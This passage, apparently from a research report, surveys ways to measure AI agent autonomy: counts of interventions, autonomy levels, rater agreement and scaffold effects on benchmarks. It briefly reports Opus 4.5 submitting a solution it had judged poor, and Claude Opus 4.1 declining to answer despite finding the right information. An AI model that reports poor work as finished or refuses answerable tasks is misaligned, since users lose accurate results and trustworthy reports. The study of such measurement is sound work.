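Among users in general, those with more experience let Claude run without approvals about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

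Whether these experienced users grant more autonomy depends on which interventions we count. Suppose a developer approves ten commands in one session without interrupting, then turns approvals off in the next session and interrupts once. Approvals fall from ten to zero, but interruptions rise from zero to one.

The interruption rate also depends on whether we count per turn or per action. Later data from Anthropic suggest that Claude takes about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts. If we combine the two studies, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 133. By that calculation, experienced users interrupt a larger share of turns only because those turns contain more actions. The comparison is rough, because one study grouped people by their number of sessions and the other by apparent expertise.

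Many interruptions don't reflect a mistake by the agent. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was adding missing technical context or making a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7%, the user had received enough help, in another 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements.

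Claude also stops to ask questions, more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it asked the user to choose between approaches, and in 13% it asked them to clarify a vague request. Another 12% were requests for missing passwords or access, which reflect how the user set up the project. Each stop ends the turn and so shortens the measured working time, but Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. An agent that guessed which tax rule applied instead of asking would have longer turns and be less useful.

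Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, which a count can't detect. An evaluator would have to examine a sample of stops, judge whether the human's answer changed what the agent did next, and look for moments when the agent should have asked but didn't.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic can see only single tool calls, the actions that its customers' agents take through its programming interface. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every action is harder in a long task, and experienced users may also take on more complex tasks. Claude made these classifications too, and in manual checks it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It could also miss human involvement, since a customer's staff might review the results later without Anthropic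 seeing the review.

### Actions per prompt

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures how much work Claude Code does per prompt rather than how long the work takes. It covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, though some led to more than 100 actions.

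A count of actions doesn't depend on the model's speed, but it still depends on the user. In typical novice sessions, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output. In expert sessions, it led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. If we counted every prompt as an intervention, the Autonomy Index would be 0.80 for the novices and 0.92 for the experts, though both used the same product.

After controlling for factors such as the type of work, the value of the task and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point expertise scale added 9% more actions. The four steps from novice to expert would add about 41%, while the raw difference is 140%. Much of the raw difference may therefore come from what experts ask for and which models they use. Claude also rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by how precisely the person gave directions. Precise directions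 probably also lead to longer runs of work, so the expertise rating and the number of actions are not fully independent.

The same study also measured who made the decisions, which minutes and action counts can't show. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to Claude or the user. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about carrying out the plan, such as which files to change. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept control of the execution, and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning. This is some evidence of convergent validity, because two quite different measures of autonomy moved in the same direction.

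The difference between these measures could matter for the sales tax bug. An agent might take 60 actions after one prompt because the developer had already specified the function, the rule and the test. Another might take only ten actions but decide for itself that discounts apply before tax, which is a more consequential decision than any the first agent made alone. The classifier can separate these cases, though its results depend on what counts as a meaningful decision.

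Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code leave out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and no person takes part in the conversation. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. Like the California reports, the studies omit the setting where people are least involved.

### The least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. Testing only whether an agent completes tasks alone would therefore miss much of its autonomy. They propose an assisted evaluation, in which a person or another AI system is available to help and the evaluator looks for the least help the agent needs to succeed.

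1. Choose a threshold $T$ for success, such as completing 80% of the tasks.
2. Run the agent with no help. If it reaches $T$, it gets the highest of their five levels of autonomy.
3. If it fails, repeat the tasks with a helper who only approves or rejects actions. In later rounds, the helper also gives advice, then shares the work, and finally takes charge.
4. Stop when the agent reaches $T$, and use records of what the helper did to assign the level.

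Suppose an agent completes 62% of its tasks alone, 71% with approvals and 84% with advice. If the threshold $T$ is 80%, the agent needs advice to reach it, but if $T$ is 70%, approvals are enough. A reported level is therefore hard to interpret without $T$, just as a time horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

Feng and colleagues outline this procedure but don't test it. One difficulty is that an agent can pass a round by luck. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 75% however much help it gets, and each round has 20 independent tasks. It will reach the 80% threshold in about 41% of rounds, so it has an 80% chance of passing at least one of the first three. It would then get one of the top three levels even though its true success rate is below the threshold. More tasks per round would reduce this problem, but the repeated rounds already make the method expensive.

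To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the evaluator expects the agent to be, then adding or removing help. This works if more help never makes the agent do worse. But they mention that users may introduce errors when a task is too complicated for them to understand. An agent might then succeed alone, fail with advice and succeed again when the user takes charge, so its measured level would depend on where the evaluator started. The helper's skill also affects the result, so evaluators would need to use the same helper for every agent.

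The procedure also doesn't seem to measure the design decision. Suppose an agent can fix the tax bug alone but habitually asks five questions when a user is present. If it continues when nobody answers, it passes the first round and gets the highest level, although its users would find that it asks a lot. A second agent with the same ability might wait for an answer that never comes and get a lower level. An evaluator could measure what the agent requests as well as what it needs by always having the helper available and counting the requests.

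Some interventions also matter more than others. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money on its own and one that needs a single approval to do so. Safety tests that measure only whether an agent can succeed unaided would treat these agents very differently, even though a user could give that approval with one click.

### Success on more complex tasks

Some researchers measure autonomy without counting interventions at all. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define it as the most complex kind of task that an agent completes often enough:

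$$\text{Autonomy} = \max\{k \mid SR(k) \ge H\}$$

Here $SR(k)$ is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity $k$, and $H$ is the success rate the user requires. This resembles METR's time horizon, with complexity in place of human working time. Wang and colleagues object to human time because it mixes the difficulty of a task with the ability of the people who do it. They also reject counting an agent's raw actions, since the count depends on which actions the agent can take.

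One scale of task complexity uses software to group an agent's clicks and commands into meaningful steps, such as "edit layout and theme", and counts the smallest of those steps. This reduces the denominator problem that affects the Autonomy Index. As a check on the scale, a language model compared tasks from neighbouring levels and judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. In the rest, the order was wrong or unclear. The steps still come from records of what agents did, so an agent's unnecessary detour could make its task look more complex than it was.

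The formula can produce odd results when success doesn't fall steadily as complexity rises. If an agent succeeds on 90%, 85%, 70% and 82% of tasks at complexities 1 to 4 and $H$ is 80%, its autonomy is 4, even though its success rate at complexity 3 is below $H$. The available tasks also limit the result. Wang and colleagues collected results from 43 benchmarks, but outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had a complexity of 6 or less. In software engineering, which had many tasks, success fell sharply as complexity rose.

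Wang and colleagues describe their measure as a capability boundary, which is a better name for it than autonomy. It can help a user decide which parts of a project to hand over to an agent. In their example, an agent is unlikely to implement a whole learning algorithm reliably enough, so their system recommends dividing the job into simpler pieces. But it doesn't measure whether the agent would ask for help with those pieces, or whether its user would let it continue without approval.

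### The agent, the user and the product

In Anthropic's view, the model, the user and the product jointly produce the autonomy we see in practice. Their contributions can be hard to separate even in one simple task. Suppose the same agent works on the sales tax bug for three developers, taking 50 steps and 20 minutes each time.

| What the developer does | Interventions | Autonomy Index | Longest unbroken work | Tax correct |
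|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each of ten commands | 10 | 0.80 | About 2 minutes | Yes |
| Turns approvals off and interrupts once to explain the tax rule | 1 | 0.98 | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Turns approvals off and leaves | 0 | 1.00 | 20 minutes | No |

The agent has the same ability in every row. The product's default setting determines whether approvals start on, and developers turn them off if they trust the agent enough. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. If Anthropic switched the default, the number of approvals could fall suddenly without any change in the model or in how much people trusted it.

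To compare two models, an evaluator can give both the same tasks in the same product with the same settings, and use a helper who follows fixed rules. TCR@$k$ suits this purpose because it combines success with the amount of help. To measure the product's effect, the evaluator would keep the model the same and change the product, as Kolluri and colleagues did.

Users' trust is harder to isolate, because people choose their own settings and tasks. A company could randomly assign new users to start with approvals on or off, then compare their interruptions and results later. Differences between the groups would come from the default. But some people would have an agent acting unsupervised without having asked for it, so the experiment would be safest on projects where the agent's changes are easy to undo. A company could also follow the same people over time to see whether they become more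 trusting.

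## Ratings of agency by experts and by models

Counting interventions requires records of an agent at work, which outsiders rarely have. They can instead study the agent and rate it on a scale, for example 3 out of 5 for autonomy. One scale can cover products as different as a coding agent and a browser that fills in forms. But the rating is a judgement, and it's of little use if someone else studying the same agent would have given a different one.

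### Five levels defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Each of their five levels corresponds to a role for the user. The table applies these levels to the sales tax bug.

| Level | User's role | How the bug gets fixed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The developer plans and does the work, and the agent suggests code when asked |
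| L2 | Collaborator | They plan together and split the work, and the developer can edit or take over the agent's part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, and the developer can reply but not take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the developer only if it's stuck or needs a password or a sign-off |
| L5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the developer can only read the logs or switch it off |

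These levels describe the agent's design, so they can differ from what a count of interventions would suggest. A developer who turns off approvals and steps away doesn't intervene, but the agent isn't at L5 if the developer could still send it a message.

The levels also indicate little about how much an agent can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. It has high autonomy but little power to affect anything.

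Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it interacts with users, and would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. Such a scheme would need different examiners to assign the same agent the same level. Feng and colleagues classify Operator, an OpenAI agent, as L2, but they don't report a test of whether other raters would agree.

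### How a rating is made

A careful rating exercise usually has the following steps.

1. Write a coding guide that describes each level and the signs that distinguish it from its neighbours.
2. Choose the evidence, which may be the product's documentation, its source code or a trial of the agent.
3. Have at least two people rate each system without seeing each other's answers.
4. Calculate how far they agree.
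5. Discuss the disagreements and record a final rating.

The fourth step has to come before the fifth, because once raters have settled their differences, their ratings no longer show how much they originally disagreed. The evidence chosen also limits what raters can see. From documentation, they may learn that the coding agent asks for approval before it runs commands, but probably not how often it stops to ask which tax rule applies.

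### The AI Agent Index

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of deployed agents. It described the components, uses and safety practices of 67 systems, based on public information and correspondence with developers.

The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer agents in more depth. It includes 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, and records 45 fields for each, from price to level of autonomy on the scale above. One of the scale's creators also worked on the index, so the results don't show how well outsiders would apply the scale.

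Seven researchers rated the agents, each covering a group of related fields for all 30 rather than every field for a few. This makes the agents easier to compare, because one person applies the same idea of L3 to all of them, but any misreading by that person also affects every agent. The researchers relied on public documents and demonstrations, opened accounts where they could, and ran no experiments.

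A second researcher reviewed every entry. The reviews turned up discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, which the researchers settled by discussion, so the first answer and the review matched for 97.3% of fields. This figure may overstate how often two people rating the agents independently would agree, because reviewers can accept answers they wouldn't have given themselves. Many fields also record simple facts, such as where the company is incorporated. Staufer and colleagues don't say how many discrepancies concerned autonomy, so the 37 could include all 30 autonomy entries or none. They report no measure of agreement beyond chance.

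Most of the autonomy ratings they discuss are ranges.

| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | L1–L4 |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2–L4 |
| Perplexity's Comet browser | L4–L5 |
| HubSpot's Breeze agents, while a user is designing them | L1–L3 |
| HubSpot's Breeze agents, when events trigger them automatically | L5 |

To qualify for the index, an agent also had to meet a minimum level of autonomy, which Staufer and colleagues took from another framework. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. They adapted their autonomy scale from the six levels of driving automation. They illustrate the framework with profiles of AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo's self-driving cars. Because the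 two wrote these profiles together, the profiles don't show whether independent raters would place the four systems at the same points.

To be included in the index, a system needed at least Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate autonomy, at which it does most tasks independently but still "relies upon input from the principal for critical determinations". Staufer and colleagues treat this as equivalent to L2 on the five-level scale. But a user who makes only the critical decisions sounds more like the approver at L4 than the collaborator at L2. If careful readers can differ by two levels when converting between the scales, a rating on either scale needs its full definition next to it.

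### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people rate the autonomy of 100 agents as low, medium or high, and choose the same level for 70 of them. Some of that agreement would occur even if they hadn't looked at the agents. If both rate 60% of agents as low, 30% as medium and 10% as high, then two people handing out levels at random in those proportions would agree on

$$p_e = 0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$$

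or 46% of the agents. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that the raters achieved beyond this level with the most they could have achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.46}{1 - 0.46} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. So 70% observed agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

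Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike, so when the levels have an order, it ignores how far apart two ratings are. For example, two pairs of raters could each have 30 disagreements and a kappa of 0.44. If the first pair's disagreements are all between neighbouring levels, while the second pair has 20 between neighbouring levels and ten between low and high, the second pair has a more serious problem.

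Weighted kappa fits ordered levels better because it counts larger disagreements more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{weighted observed disagreement}}{\text{weighted chance disagreement}}$$

If a difference of one level counts as 0.5 and two levels as 1, chance would give a weighted disagreement of $0.5 \times 0.42 + 1 \times 0.12 = 0.33$. The observed disagreement is 0.15 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, so weighted kappa is 0.55 and 0.39. Someone who thinks the step from L4 to L5 matters more than the step from L1 to L2 could choose different weights.

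Both statistics compare two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, but it ignores the order of the levels and normally needs the same number of ratings for every system. Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, for unordered categories, ordered levels or numerical scores, and when some ratings are missing. It would suit a project where three people rate agents but skip any whose documentation they can't assess.

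### Rating agents from their code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between raters beyond chance in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They read the source code without running it and rated each application on five attributes with three levels each. Their guide listed settings to look for, such as AutoGen's setting for human input. An application that never asks for human input gets the highest level of autonomy on the corresponding attribute.

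Overall, Fleiss' kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. It varied considerably between attributes.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Fleiss' kappa | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Steps fixed in advance | No limit on interactions | 0.67 | 80% |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 | 84% |
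| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host computer | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs | 0.47 | 74% |
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 | 78% |

Cihon and colleagues published the kappas but not the raw agreement, so the figures in the last column are estimates, based on the assumption that the raters used each level about as often as it appears in the final, agreed ratings.

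By this estimate, the raters agreed about as often on actions as on orchestration, but the kappa for actions is less than half as high. Eight of the ten applications were finally rated at the highest level for actions, so raters who chose that level most of the time would agree about 68% of the time by chance. The final ratings for orchestration were more evenly spread, so chance agreement is about 38%. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters are confused or that the systems are too similar to test the raters. A better test would include more applications that can only converse or use a few fixed tools.

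The overall kappa of 0.64 is higher than the average for the five attributes, 0.54. Pooling the attributes makes the ratings more varied, because applications usually rate high for actions and low or medium for observability. This lowers the agreement expected by chance and raises kappa, even though the raters are no better at telling one application from another.

These figures are rough because they come from only ten applications. If one rater had changed one answer about actions, the kappa for that attribute could have moved by about 0.1.

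Cihon and colleagues explain some of the disagreements. Developers can give an application extra abilities through their own tools or other frameworks, and a reader looking at AutoGen's settings may miss these. An application that seems confined may still reach other systems through their APIs. Raters also struggled to distinguish logs that help a developer from information that shows the user what the agent is doing.

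Two of the applications show how much the guide left open. Cihon and colleagues say that Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama each have one component that involves a person, while the components that carry out the work don't. The guide assigns the middle level to a mixture of settings, but the final ratings for this attribute put Dream Team at the highest level of autonomy and GraphRag_Ollama at the lowest. This may be because Dream Team uses the person as a fallback, while GraphRag_Ollama uses the person as its main source of input. That distinction is sensible, but someone who followed only the guide would have rated them the same.

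Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. The coding agent's source code would show whether it can ask questions, but whether it asks about the tax rule depends largely on the model. Cihon and colleagues accept that code inspection misses behaviour that appears only in use, but it avoids running an agent that might do harm. They hope to use AI tools to apply the method to many more applications.

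### Models as raters

Staufer and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check their index for errors. The model searched the web for evidence about each entry, then wrote its own version with a confidence rating. A person compared the two versions and verified every source. Because the model saw the existing entry before it answered, its agreement with the researchers would be weak evidence that the entry was right. The paper reports no agreement figure.

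Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. A low score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it's operating independently. The company deliberately set no criteria for each number so that Claude could consider factors the researchers hadn't anticipated. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, but not as precise measurements.

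Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

| What the agents were doing | Average autonomy |
|---|---|
| Security tests that attempt to gain extra access and steal credentials | 8.3 |
| Automated checks of a system's health | 8.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 |
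| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 |

Claude scored sending reminders almost as high as trading cryptocurrency, although trading requires deciding what to buy and when, and sending reminders requires few decisions. It may have given both high scores because no person was directing the agent at the time. That is a reasonable reading of "operating independently", but a human rater who took the phrase to mean how much the agent decides would have scored the reminders much lower.

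### What agreement with people was checked

Anthropic says it validated Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. On the separate question of human involvement, the check showed that Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, as mentioned earlier, but was nearly always right when it detected nobody. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Claude found a person in the loop in 73% of tool calls. If 15% of those labels were wrong, the true figure would be about 62%.

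Anthropic's post doesn't report how closely the autonomy scores agree with human ratings. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff couldn't read customers' tool calls, so they couldn't score the same calls themselves. Averaging nearly a million scores reduces Claude's random errors, but if Claude consistently mistakes scheduled jobs for highly autonomous work, the average will still include that error.

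Researchers could check Claude's scores against people's on a few hundred transcripts that people are allowed to read, such as those of Anthropic's own staff or of volunteers. Several people would score them without seeing Claude's scores, and the researchers would calculate Krippendorff's alpha or weighted kappa for each pair of raters. If Claude agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, it could reasonably stand in for one of them. Having Claude score the same calls twice would test only its consistency.

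A model's accuracy on one kind of judgement is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. GPT-5 nearly always agreed with a person on the depth of the four-in-a-row search trees, which can be counted, but the model that rated test items for Romero and colleagues matched the intended range less than a third of the time. Scoring autonomy without fixed criteria is probably more like rating those test items.

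In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The "leads" category includes work that people supervise, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

If the models had often mistaken ordinary assistance for leadership, the February figure would have been higher than 1%. An error that small can't explain a rise to 26% if it stayed constant, but it may not have. As Claude takes on more of each project, more of the work falls near the border between helping and leading, where a rater is most likely to go wrong. Changing the model that does the rating could also move the border. Ruling out these explanations would require people to rate samples from both months and a single model to rate the same samples. Even then, a model may share blind spots with the model whose work it rates. For example,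 it might describe a project as Claude's because Claude wrote most of the text, when a person had decided which experiment was worth running.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement arises because each level combines several features. On the five-level scale, moving from L2 to L3 means that the agent does more of the planning and that the user may lose the ability to take over. A coding agent could plan the whole repair itself, as at L3, and still let the developer edit its work at any moment, as at L2. Neighbouring levels can also differ only slightly. In Feng and colleagues' example of writing a research report, an L3 agent asks what the user wants, while an L4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. Many real agents do both. Lassiter and Bent point out that the word "agent" has no agreed definition, so raters may also differ on what they are rating.

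A more detailed coding guide can reduce these disagreements, for example by stating that the ability to take over decides the level, regardless of what the agent plans. Such a rule makes the ratings more repeatable, but it also ties the scale to one feature, which may not be the one its users care about.

Missing documentation causes a different kind of disagreement. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of their 1,350 fields, and four of the 30 agents had no documented way to stop them. If the documentation doesn't mention a way to step in during a task, one rater may conclude that there isn't one and choose L5, while another may assume that the documentation is incomplete and choose L4. Staufer and colleagues record "None found" when they have no information and "None" only when they have confirmed that a feature is absent. They also gave the companies four weeks to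 correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

A missing setting is easier to interpret in code, because frameworks have defaults. If a developer hasn't set a limit on how long AutoGen's agents can interact, the guide used by Cihon and colleagues treats the interaction as unbounded and assigns the highest level for orchestration.

Raters may disagree about a configurable product because they have different settings in mind, and more documentation won't settle that, since they may all have read it correctly. Claude Code is L1 in its planning mode, where it is close to a simple chatbot, and L4 when the user turns on automatic approval, which lets it take many steps without asking. Staufer and colleagues told their raters to assess the most capable version of each platform that a user could readily set up. Rating the default settings instead would give lower levels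 for many products, and might better describe what most people use. Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's defaults. In Claude Code, however, automatic approval is more common among experienced users.

Reporting a range lets raters avoid choosing between the settings, but it can hide disagreement. If one rater thinks ChatGPT Agent is L2 and another thinks it's L4, they can settle on L2–L4 without either changing their mind. A range also makes it hard to compare products, since L1–L4 is neither above nor below L2–L3. Raters can avoid both problems by treating each configuration as a separate system. For the coding agent, they would rate planning mode, the default with approvals, and automatic approval separately, then calculate agreement across all configurations.

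## How prompts, scaffolds and scoring rules change the results

Two people can rate Claude Code at different autonomy levels and both be right if they have different settings in mind. Similarly, a model's score on a set of tasks depends on its scaffold, the wording of the prompt, the token and time budget, and the rule for what counts as a success.

### A ranking that flips

Suppose two models, A and B, attempt the same bugs in the two scaffolds from the opening example, one of which provides more error messages and allows more attempts than the other. The success rates are invented, and we assume enough runs that chance doesn't affect them.

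| | Full messages, fifty attempts | "Failed" only, three attempts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 48% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Average | 66% | 52% | 59% |

Suppose model A scores 12 points higher than model B with one scaffold and 8 points lower with another. Two evaluators who each use a different one of these scaffolds will disagree about which model is better, though neither has made a mistake. The results may differ because A relies on error messages, while B reads the code more carefully before its first edit.

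To see where the differences come from, we can split each score into parts:

$$\text{score}_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, 59. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, and the scaffold effect $\beta_s$ is $+7$ for full messages and $-7$ for the other scaffold. The interaction $\gamma_{ms}$ is the remainder, which is $+5$ for A with full messages, since $59 + 1 + 7 + 5 = 72$. Squaring each effect and summing over the four cells gives 4 for the model (about 1% of the variation), 196 for the scaffold (65%) and 100 for the interaction (33%).

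A scaffold can change the ranking of two models only if it affects them differently, which is the interaction between model and scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, therefore adds the interaction to the scaffold's own effect and calls the sum the harness share. In the invented table, the harness share is 99%.

### How much comes from the scaffold

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models and five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits every guest. Among the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, differences between models accounted for 95.7% of the variation in success rates.

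That figure depends on which models are compared. The weakest model passed 18.8% of attempts and the strongest 62.5%, a gap no scaffold could close. The three best models were only 1.1 points apart on average. The first two rows of the table come from Koc and colleagues' analysis, and the third applies the same calculation to their published scores.

| Models compared | Model | Scaffold | Interaction, including chance |
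|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Best five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| Best three | 2% | 55% | 43% |

So the scaffold matters most when the models are close, which is also when people most want to know which is better. The ranking flipped in practice too. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 65.3% to 61.0% in a scaffold called Pi, and lost by 55.4% to 63.0% in Claude Code. (Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, another of the five scaffolds, which had the highest average by a hundredth of a point.)

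In other studies too, models usually matter more than scaffolds when the models differ a lot. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Two of the models' scores varied by less than two points between scaffolds, while the score of the third, Inkling, varied by 7.5. For Kimi K3, one of the two stable models, the scaffold mainly changed token use, from 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi to 2.6 million in a simpler scaffold.

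Dan and colleagues also attributed 2.7% of the variation to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. These figures are very different from the ones above because they describe single attempts, where most of the variation comes from the task and from chance, rather than averages over 100 tasks. The percentage attributed to scaffolds means little without knowing whether it describes single attempts or averages, and which models were included.

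Some individual comparisons show larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed a single setting in a customer-service test, and GPT-4o's success rate changed by 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. Repeating one of the runs changed a score by two tasks, so chance could explain a good part of the difference.

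Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that Claude models did better at web browsing in a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Scaffolds built for one benchmark usually beat a general-purpose scaffold, in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software bugs and 9 of 12 on reproducing scientific papers.

We can't tell from these results which part of a scaffold makes the difference because, as Koc and colleagues acknowledge, changing scaffolds changes the prompt, the tools and the software at once.

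The scaffold can change measures of agency even when it hardly changes the success rate. In *ShellBench*, agents made on average 59% more tool calls in Claude Code than their own average across scaffolds, and rewrote their answers 53% more often. If the financial audit that gave an Autonomy Index of 0.90 took 59% more steps with the same five interventions, the index would rise to 0.94, and the agent would look more persistent by any count of actions. The effect is larger still when the scaffold decides what needs approval, as in Kolluri and colleagues' tests of o3-mini.

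### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR usually measures time horizons in its own general-purpose scaffolds. To check whether these hold models back, METR (2026) compared them with Claude Code and Codex on the same task suite. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, having already measured it in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex, having already measured it in Triframe, in which one copy of the model advises, several propose actions and others rate the proposals before the agent carries out the best one.

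Neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed the scaffold METR compared it with. METR resampled the results with its usual bootstrap and counted how often each scaffold gave the longer horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

This is surprising, since Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned these products for their own models. METR suggests that the products suit interactive work, in which a person often checks on the agent. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report and an offer to do more, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, judged its solution poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. METR speculates that the model may avoid un-ticking items on a to-do list.

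METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary horizon. But METR's versions of both products were rough, and it didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might use Codex better. METR doubts that this would more than double the horizon. The intervals around individual horizons are also wide, so METR could have missed a moderate difference. It concludes only that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models.

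Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro but produced no measurable gain on METR's suite. The two comparisons used different tasks and different baseline scaffolds. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the stronger of its own scaffolds for that model.

### Prompts, effort and budgets

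The motivational messages discussed earlier change how hard a model tries. Other changes of wording affect what the model thinks the task is.

Dan and colleagues describe a coding task that required agents to use the name of an application's folder when they couldn't read the application's own name. Agents returned "Sample.app" and failed because a hidden test expected "Sample". Once the instructions mentioned removing the extension, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which no earlier configuration had done. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every earlier configuration, and the frontier systems now all solve 15. The old scores on these tasks made the agents look less capable because the instructions were incomplete.

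Evaluators can also prompt for caution without meaning to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues found that the instructions for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tell agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence. The benchmark's instructions also tell agents to return a blank answer if they find nothing, while the scaffold's instructions told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they had no answer, and the benchmark scored the explanation as wrong.

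Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, has less predictable effects. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and higher effort did not improve results in 21 of them. *ShellBench* tested newer models, and 11 of 12 did better at their highest setting than at their lowest, but the gains varied enough to change the models' ranking.

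| Model | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.4% | 56.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 37.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.8% | 48.9% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is level with Astra at the lowest setting and eight points behind at the highest. Sonnet 5.5 starts behind Muse Wonder 1.0 but overtakes it at higher settings. Companies also define their settings differently, so "high" for one model may mean much more computation than "high" for another.

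Results also depend on whether a model can write out its reasoning. In path-tracing tests by Xu and colleagues, models planned much further when they could write out their steps. Time horizons should likewise be shorter when measured without written reasoning, at least on tasks that need more steps than a model can work through in one pass.

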